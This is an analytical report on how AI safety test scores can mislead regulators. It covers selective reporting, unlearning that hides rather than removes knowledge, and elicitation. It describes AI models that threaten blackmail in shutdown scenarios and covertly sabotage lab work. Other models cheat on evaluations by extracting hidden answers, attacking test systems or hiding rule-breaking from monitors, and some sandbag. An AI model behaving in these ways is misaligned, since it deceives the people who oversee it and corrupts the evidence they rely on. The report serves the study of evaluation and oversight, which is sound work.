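Even an accurate test result can go out of date if the model changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Companies can also change a model's instructions or filters without changing its name, and the rules seldom specify which changes require a new test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer no marks for testing frequency because the developer wrote in its framework only that it "typically" repeats tests as a model nears or completes training. If testing stops at release, an update the next week can make the model less safe without affecting the published score.

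### Picking the best of many

Reporting only the best of several scores overstates a model's quality, as with the 20 equally good versions in the earlier example. If a law sets a pass mark, this can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose every version has a true score of 93 on a refusal test, chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 2 points, and the law requires 95.

| Versions tested | Expected best score, in points above the true level | Chance that at least one passes |
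|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 29% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 58% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 82% |
| 27 | 4.0 | 99% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The expected gain is proportional to the noise, so halving the standard deviation would halve the gain. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, and even 100 versions would add only about 5 points. But a model that should narrowly fail needs only a small gain, and with 27 tries it is almost certain to pass.

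If the versions really differ, part of the gain is real. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 5.7 points above the average version and keep about half of that lead on a fresh test. Testing many versions is a sensible way to choose a product, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as if it came from a single test.

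Developers can also report a different version of a model on each benchmark. If one version scores 90 on mathematics and 70 on programming, and another scores 70 and 90, a developer that reports the better result each time will advertise 90 on both, even though customers can't buy a model that scores 90 on both.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-documented dispute about such selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena uses a statistical method to estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses, and reports this as a score. A model that scores 50 points higher than another should win about 57 percent of their contests.

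Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several versions privately and published only the best version's score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10.

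The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper is inconsistent, reporting a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for only 10 in another. In a small experiment on the Arena itself, they also entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

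In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated that the true effect was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink towards zero as new users voted. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlapped, and that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for. Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors and has its own models on the leaderboard, had tested nine versions.

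The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the best of several scores benefits from this noise. The identical entries had margins of about 20 points either way. If these are 95 percent intervals, picking the best of 27 identical entries would raise the score by about 20 points, which is more than LMArena's estimate and much less than the simulated gains. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply, on social media, had ignored the issue of choosing the best of many versions.

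LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the inflation. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. A release permit would offer less protection, because it usually depends on a score at one moment. The model would already be on the market by the time new results showed that the score was too high.

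Private testing may also help a developer train for the leaderboard, because it reveals what users ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because an AI judge scores this benchmark.

Regardless of how many versions it tested, Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena from the one people could download. In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta claimed an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. LMArena later said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. According to The Decoder (2025), the version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent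 emoticons. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. Neowin reported that the downloadable model ranked below rivals that were already months old. A Meta executive denied manipulating the results.

According to The Decoder, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview published in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account fits what LMArena had found nine months earlier.

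A high rank on the Arena brought Meta publicity, but no law made Llama 4's release depend on it. The votes also measured how much people liked the answers, not how safe they were. The case shows that selection is easy and that a large company considered it worthwhile even without a legal reward. It doesn't show how often developers would do the same when reporting to a regulator, who could punish them for a misleading report.

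### What developers leave out

Evidence about safety reports comes mostly from studies that count what developers publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They gave each a score from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

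That gap probably exaggerates how much less diligent developers are. The researchers found most of the outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so studies that ignored a subject rarely entered the sample, but they included developers' reports regardless of which subjects those covered. The scores also measure how fully a source describes its tests, so a developer that tested thoroughly and published nothing would get a zero.

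Changes over time are more informative. Developers' reports on environmental impact averaged between 1.4 and 2.3 in the last three quarters of 2022, but below 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Across all developers, reporting on bias also fell, though it recovered somewhat in the last quarter studied.

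*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, found a similar decline, with the average score falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies generally published results of capability and risk tests, but said little about their methods or how much the training data overlapped with the test.

These studies mostly cover everyday harms. For chemical and biological weapons, Reed and colleagues compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. They chose some of the most detailed reports available. Each of 16 of the standard's 23 criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report, but no report met any of the other seven. For example, no report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers had brought out the model's best performance, or a concrete description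 of results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

### Innocent and strategic omissions

Developers often have good reasons to leave something out. Testing in many languages is expensive, for instance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes an exercise that covered two models, ten languages and five kinds of harm, and still needed people to check the AI judge's verdicts. Some subjects don't have good tests yet, as one of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said of bias. Finally, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that full test transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and suggests removing the sensitive parts or restricting who can read them.

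A developer's past disclosures can help test these explanations. Companies that once published their environmental impact evidently knew how to estimate it, so a lack of methods can't explain why they stopped. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product or "if regulation forces us".

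Comparing a developer's report with those of its rivals can also reveal omissions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human experts' scores on a virology test, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both included them. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores for all six of Google's chemical and biological tests, Gemini beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. Cost is an unlikely reason for the omission because such scores had already been published elsewhere, but it could have been an oversight. OpenAI has a better excuse for using an easier virology format, because the test's makers recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out.

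A developer that withholds details because they are hazardous or commercially valuable should still be willing to show them to an independent reviewer in confidence, since neither reason would explain a refusal. Reed and colleagues propose that such a reviewer could publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

If developers skip tests for reasons unrelated to the score, their models should do about as well on the tests they skip as on those they report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made this comparison for general ability, using nine recent benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported and ten that none had. Models looked slightly more capable on the reported set, by 0.12 units on a scale where they normally gain about 0.55 a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced gaps this large often enough that the difference was not statistically significant.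 This counts against the idea that selective reporting badly distorts the overall picture of AI progress. But with so few benchmarks, the method could easily miss a modest effect, and it can't detect a single developer that hides one bad safety result.

The most direct evidence would be a dated record of every version a developer tested and every result it saw. The record would show whether the developer dropped a test before running it, which a shortage of money or time could explain, or after a poor result, which would need a better explanation. Without such records, outsiders have to run the missing tests themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

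## Does training a model to pass remove the danger?

A developer that has to use someone else's questions can still train its model until it passes. Suppose a model used to explain how to make a nerve agent but, after more training, no longer does so anywhere in a regulator's test. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and refuse to share it. It may also have stopped answering only in situations that resemble the test, and still answer a user who approaches the subject differently. The score is the same in all three cases, and one round of training can produce a mix of them.

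The difference matters more when anyone can download the model, because people can then train it further, and a refusal protects the public only if it still works after that training. If people can use the model only through the developer's own service, the developer can also add filters and ban abusers, so a dependable refusal may be enough protection.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until refusing becomes its likely response. The model can learn to do this without losing what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning on a related task can revive them. They report that several hundred steps or fewer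 of further training are consistently enough to undo existing protections in downloadable models. Each step is a single update of the model's parameters, so this is very little work compared with the original training.

Some protections are outside the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A clean result on a hacking test of the released product would therefore reflect Anthropic's filters and give almost no indication of what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model.

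### Unlearning and how to reverse it

Unlearning methods are meant to go further and remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. One approach reverses ordinary training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make a text more likely. The developer instead makes dangerous texts less likely, while continuing to train on harmless ones to keep the model useful. Another method, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up and leaves it alone otherwise. A developer can also train the model on wrong answers.

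Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether these methods remove knowledge or hide it. They count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has lost that fact, its parameters should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test.

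They took sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. They applied unlearning to all five parts, mostly in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Then they fine-tuned the model on four of the parts and tested it on the fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help with the date of an unrelated one, so any improvement on the fifth part had to come from knowledge that was still in the model.

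Most of the knowledge came back. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, the ratio was at least 88 percent with every method, provided the unlearning had left the model's other knowledge largely intact. If the original model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly (an illustrative figure), a ratio of 88 percent would put the unlearned model at about 62 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent on four-option questions, so about four-fifths of the real knowledge would have returned.

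The exception was a set of invented people's birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before making it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the ratio stayed below 35 percent, probably not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently added knowledge is superficial and easier to remove. This matters when judging a developer's evidence, because some unlearning studies use facts planted this way, which makes the methods look more durable than they are.

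This test can prove that knowledge was hidden, but not that it was removed. For example, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable results so far come from keeping the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They flagged any document containing at least two keywords linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every flagged document, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. A milder version used a small language model in the last phase of training to readmit flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

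The filtered models did badly on a public multiple-choice benchmark of biology related to weapons, but they did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training withstood.

But when the researchers supplied dangerous information in the prompt, as an internet search might, the filtered models could use it. Combining filtering with a method similar to RMU helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

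The size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain, because these models were small and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it got half the benchmark's questions right. They also drew their keywords from documents that the benchmark's makers had collected, so the filter may fit this benchmark better than it fits the whole subject. That worries me less because the filter removed one document in twelve rather than a handful of papers. Filtering also suits knowledge that few customers need, so it is of little use against hacking, which overlaps too much with programming.

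A possible compromise is to train the model so that dangerous knowledge is stored in separate modules, which the developer can switch on for vetted researchers and off for everyone else. Anthropic published a study of this method in July 2026. If a developer used this method, a regulator would have to know which modules were active during a test and which copies of the model contained them.

### Training on near-copies of a test

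A tendency is harder to remove than a fact, because there is no list of documents to leave out of the training data. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests for what it calls agentic misalignment. In the best-known test, a model working for a fictional company reads emails showing that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Testers record whether the model threatens to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away.

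The researchers first tried the obvious method of training against the test. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over three tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

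The training did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit that it hadn't imitated, even though the problem looks solved on these figures alone. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect but not much rarer.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in this way. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the later 4.6 models in situations far from its training. If a law had made release depend on the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 would have passed as easily as its better-behaved successors. Anthropic had no such legal incentive, and it disclosed the problem itself.

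Small details of a scenario also changed the result. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had tied the model's good behavior partly to the character Claude, and that under another name the model fell back on what it had read about AIs elsewhere, including in science fiction.

Neither 22 percent nor 1 percent is an estimate of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher on the blackmail study, told Transformer that his team kept closing off the model's harmless options until the harmful one looked best. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this type for lacking control conditions and for exaggerated interpretations.

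### Evaluation awareness

As in the refusal example, training on test scenarios may also teach a model to recognise tests. This is the main difficulty in interpreting work such as the September 2025 study on training models not to act covertly, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which builds tests for deceptive behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cite this study to support the claim that a model may act differently if it recognises an evaluation.

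Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation may be a test. Lynch and colleagues did this in new simulations, designed after Anthropic had reported much better results on the old blackmail tests. In one simulation, set in an AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro made such a remark in 12 of 20 runs, while no model from outside Google did so in more than 2 of 20.

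Gemini didn't clearly behave better when it suspected a test. It secretly interfered with the laboratory's work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show much, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures. But the results suggest that awareness of a test may not always make a model look safer than it is.

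A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so its silence is weak evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, describes checking 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the card, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. In the commentary, thezvi objects that this assumption could fail just when models become dangerous enough for it to matter. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, is also unsure whether today's assessment techniques would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year from now.

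Remarks about being tested could also become a target. If a developer discarded every version of a model that made such remarks, it would select for versions that don't make them, including some that recognise tests.

### Training that carries over

Training against tests can still be useful. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These differ a lot from the blackmail test, where the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits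 of the documents survived later rounds of training.

The broadest evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small models that each had one of ten faults, including deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks, and revealing private information. For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks. They knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test items.

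The scoring rule made it hard for a method to win by concentrating on one benchmark. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions by multiplying them together and taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks gets 0.5. One that closes 90 percent on the first, 60 percent on the second and nothing on the third has the same ordinary average, but its geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

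The gains held up on tests that the agents had not used. For all ten faults, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents knew existed but couldn't identify by name. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In automated audits of one, three or five conversation turns, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. The audits are the stronger evidence, because the researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to audit. When the agents could work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is consistent with Anthropic's experience with the blackmail test.

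A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in 10 an agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. Some agents also tried to hide rule-breaking from the systems that checked their work. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best had been flagged, and only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault.

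The study also has limits as evidence for regulators. The target models were small, each method had about 30 minutes of training, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score in an alignment audit to 65 percent, close to the released model's score of 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so this result is much weaker evidence than the main experiment that gains carry over beyond the test used in training.

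Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger is greater in research that is hard to check, where an automated programme could produce convincing evidence of safety containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research.

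### Single questions and refusal rates

In a research paper on 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised two common kinds of safety score, one of which is the refusal rate. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on it but fail people who need support, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests, as China's standard already does.

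The other is any score based on single questions. People often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. Anthropic's example, described by Business Standard, is a user who disguises a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, and the plan becomes clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic has another AI model play the user, so that each message can respond to the last answer, and fails the tested model for a single inappropriate reply.

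That rule can change a score a lot. Suppose a model replies safely to 98 percent of messages and its mistakes are independent. About 18 percent of ten-message conversations would then contain at least one unsafe reply. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a user who gets one unsafe answer can build on it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) therefore tracks how often replies are safe at each turn, and keeps counting after the first failure.

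Longer tests don't always make a model look worse. Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in the subject, tested attacks on 15 models in single questions and in longer conversations. The success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models, with attacks working better in conversations for some and in single questions for others. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite worked 34 percent of the time in single questions and 8 percent in conversations. A regulator that used only one format would rank some of these models wrongly.

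### What a regulator may infer from a clean result

A developer's claim that a dangerous capability is gone needs more evidence than a low score. The claim becomes credible if the score stays low after testers fine-tune the model on related material, change the format of the questions and let it search the internet. The regulator may then infer that the model lacks the knowledge, but the inference holds only up to the amount of retraining that the testers tried. Records of what the developer filtered out of the training data would strengthen the case, because testers can't determine from test results alone whether knowledge is absent or well hidden.

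When a model still has the capability but refuses to use it, a clean result means the protections withstood the attacks testers tried on that version of the product. That can justify offering the model to the public through a service the developer controls, but not releasing it for download. The regulator should assume that anyone who steals a copy has the full capability.

For a tendency such as deception or blackmail, a score of zero is evidence mainly about scenarios like those in the test. If misconduct also fell in different kinds of scenario that weren't used in training, as it did in most of Chen and colleagues' audits, the regulator has some reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere. If the developer trained on near-copies of the test and nothing else improved, the score shows mainly that the training worked on the test. The regulator can't tell from the score which of these happened,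 but the developer knows what it trained on, and a law could require it to disclose this.

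## How far does a score depend on how hard the tester tries?

A developer can change a capability test score without changing the model or the questions, because the score depends on elicitation. Testers can improve the prompts and tools or allow more attempts and computing power. They can also fine-tune the model or use a version without its trained refusals.

A capability test usually counts refusals as failures. If a model could complete 70 percent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half the tasks at random (illustrative numbers), it will score about 35 percent, even though anyone who gets past the refusals could use it to complete 70 percent.

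### More attempts and more computation

If a model has a chance p of solving a task in each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task in 5 percent of single attempts therefore has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring if attempts take little money or effort and the attacker can tell when one has worked. A hacker usually can tell, but someone with 50 different sets of instructions for growing a pathogen may not know which is right.

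The formula describes a single task, so applying it to a benchmark average can mislead. A model that scores 5 percent may have a 5 percent chance of solving each task, or it may always solve 5 tasks in 100 and never the other 95. With 50 attempts per task, the score rises to about 92 percent in the first case and stays at 5 percent in the second. A tester can't tell the two cases apart from a single round of testing.

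In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much generous testing raises scores. They used results from 12 leading models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every test. They allowed 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt and, on the five benchmarks outside hacking, up to 999 submissions. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, though this figure comes from just 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On a medical benchmark and one of the two programming benchmarks, the extra tokens added only about 0.3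 points.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks where the researchers studied them. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. These gains count a task as solved if any submission was correct, which is more appropriate for an attacker who can check the results than for an ordinary user.

On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On one long simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, and the other two had levelled off. Newer models also scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a developer that uses the same modest budget every year may understate each new model's abilities by more than it did the last model's.

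### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on it. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

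The gap was larger still for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra reached 96.7 percent in OpenAI's preferred set-up. The 99.9 percent result cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 percent result about $26,000, so careful elicitation doesn't always cost more.

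Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize publishes both because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator worried about misuse should care more about the higher score, since attackers can use those features too. But it is a mistake to compare one model's score on the standard harness with another model's score on the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol had used the standard harness.

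OpenAI investigated because it thought the score was too low. The company would have had much less reason to look for the two settings if ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of dangerous capabilities and a score of 7.8 percent had exempted it from an expensive duty.

### When the model cheats

Models can also score too high because they cheat. METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

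| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. If a law had imposed a duty at 40 hours (an illustrative figure), whether the duty applied would have depended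 on how the tester counted cheating.

Sol is not an isolated case. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. In these tests, a model must follow set rules while finding a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The rates for the five models ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the machine running the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also found leaked solutions and attempts to game the grading in its own tests of AI agents.

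Cheating can overstate capability because the scoring software checks only whether the model has the flag. Suppose a model finds 55 of 100 flags by hacking and looks up another 8 online. It would score 63 percent and cross a 60 percent trigger, although it would have scored only 55 percent without cheating.

AISI's rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has inflated those results. But it treats the rates as minimums, because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. Asking the models didn't help much, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced none in 87 percent of the cases where it cheated.

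Marking a run as a failure can hide behaviour that is worse than the ability being tested. During a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. A score of zero would be correct for that task, but it would not show the attempt, which the regulator would want to know about.

A developer also has some discretion in how it treats cheating. Finding broken rules can lower the score, so a developer has a reason to search every transcript if it wants a low score and not to look if it wants a high one. Choosing the method before the test removes most of that discretion, and publishing the result under each method, as METR did, lets readers see how much the choice affects the score.

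### Why a weak test is tempting

When a high score brings duties, a half-hearted test can save the developer money on both the testing and the duties. The developer can choose a respectable setup, with a standard harness and a published token budget, and report the result accurately. To prove that the test was too weak, a regulator would have to show that a better one gives a higher score, which usually means running it.

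Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify claiming that they have elicited a model's abilities well enough when the danger is misuse. Testers need more access than the public gets, such as a model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. METR had part of this access with Sol, because OpenAI supplied a version that METR calls "railfree". For harm that a model might cause on its own, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have.

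Testers can have honest reasons to hold back. AISI sets up its tests to bring out a model's maximum capability, and in one evaluation the agents carried out malicious activity on the code-sharing platform GitHub. A developer might reasonably cut off internet access to prevent this, and so get a lower score.

A regulator could compare the effort a developer puts into different tests of the same model. If the developer advertises a programming score obtained with memory features and 10 million tokens per task, it should give the model the same help on the hacking test unless it can explain why not. The regulator can check this from records, without knowing the model's true hacking score.

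### Finding a hidden ability

Elicitation is harder if a model has learned to underperform. To study this, researchers hide an ability and then see which methods bring it back. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password.

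For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject could also unlock others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. Results were less reliable when the researchers had no good examples and could only tell the model which of its own answers were correct. When nearly all of a model's visible attempts at mathematics were wrong, they had few correct answers to reward.

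*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on locked models of this kind. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities in that comparison, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, failed.

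Le and colleagues partly overturn the earlier conclusion about steering. Earlier attempts nudged the model's internal activity in a promising direction, whereas Le and colleagues set it to the value it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models. In the model they examined most closely, almost nothing happened until the adjustment was about 60 percent of the way to the honest value, and then the ability returned, which would explain why gentle nudges failed. But the honest value for these models came from runs with the password, which an outside tester wouldn't have, although a few honest examples may be enough. The method also failed against a different kind of lock that keeps rerouting the model's internal activity.

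*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise. One team of researchers prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify which ones. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

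Training on one correct example of the task fully restored the hidden abilities of both underperforming models. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This is a problem for a regulator who wants to punish such underperformance, though it hardly matters to one who only wants to know what a model can do.

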